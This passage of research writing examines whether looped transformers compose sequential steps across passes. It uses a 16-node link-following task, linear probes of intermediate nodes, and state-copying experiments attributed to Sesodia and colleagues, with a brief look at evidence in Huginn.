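Even if a flat loop matches a full stack, it may not be refining an estimate. Suppose its block finds the node that the current node leads to. If A leads to B and B leads to C, the first pass changes the state from A to B, and the second changes it from B to C. Both passes use the same weights, but the second needs the result of the first, so the loop is composing two steps.

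A loop can switch between different operations. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model can simulate an ordinary model with only a few distinct layers, with a small increase in size. The state then has to determine which operation comes next.

Sesodia and colleagues looked for composition in small models trained to follow links. Each prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, then asks which node lies a given number of hops from a starting node. They compared a looped model, which runs four layers eight times, with an ordinary model, which has 32 separate layers and eight times as many weights. With the same training settings, the looped model learned the task in all five runs and the ordinary model in none.

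However, the ordinary model solved the task in four of five runs when Sesodia and colleagues lowered the learning rate. Looping therefore mainly made the task easier to learn. Csordás and colleagues had similarly found that a model with shared layers used more of its depth on arithmetic.

Linear probes at the token just before the answer showed when each node became readable. On questions with eight hops, the model with eight passes advanced about one hop per pass. A model with four passes, each through eight layers, fitted several hops into a pass. In two of the three runs examined with this pattern of results, a model with 16 passes reached the answer by pass 12 and did not move on to another node in the remaining passes.

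By contrast, in the ordinary model that learned the task at the lower rate, no node beyond the start was readable for the first 25 layers on four-hop questions. All three intermediate nodes and the answer then appeared between layers 26 and 30. The first 25 layers could still have joined links together at other tokens, where the probes would not have detected it, as in the doubling scheme from the previous section.

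To check whether the looped model used the nodes that the probes found, Sesodia and colleagues copied its state from one prompt into another with the same links but a different starting node. When they copied the state after the second of eight passes, the model gave the source prompt's answer every time in two of three runs. But the copied state may still have contained the source prompt's starting node, and the six remaining passes could have been enough to follow all six hops from there.

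They also copied a state from a prompt with different links. If later passes depend only on the current node, the first hops should follow that prompt's links and the rest should follow the links in the prompt that received the state. The model gave the answer expected from this mixed route in only one of five runs. The intermediate nodes clearly appear in order, but this test gives little support to the idea that the next pass depends only on the current node.

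Evidence for such chains in looped language models is even weaker. Sesodia and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues that found only limited signs of one in Huginn. That study used lenses but no trained probes, and even in the small link-following models, the logit lens tracked every hop in only one run for each number of passes. Huginn was also trained with a varying number of passes, so it was less likely to learn a particular step for each one. Probing it for intermediate steps is difficult because ordinary text rarely comes with a known correct result for each.
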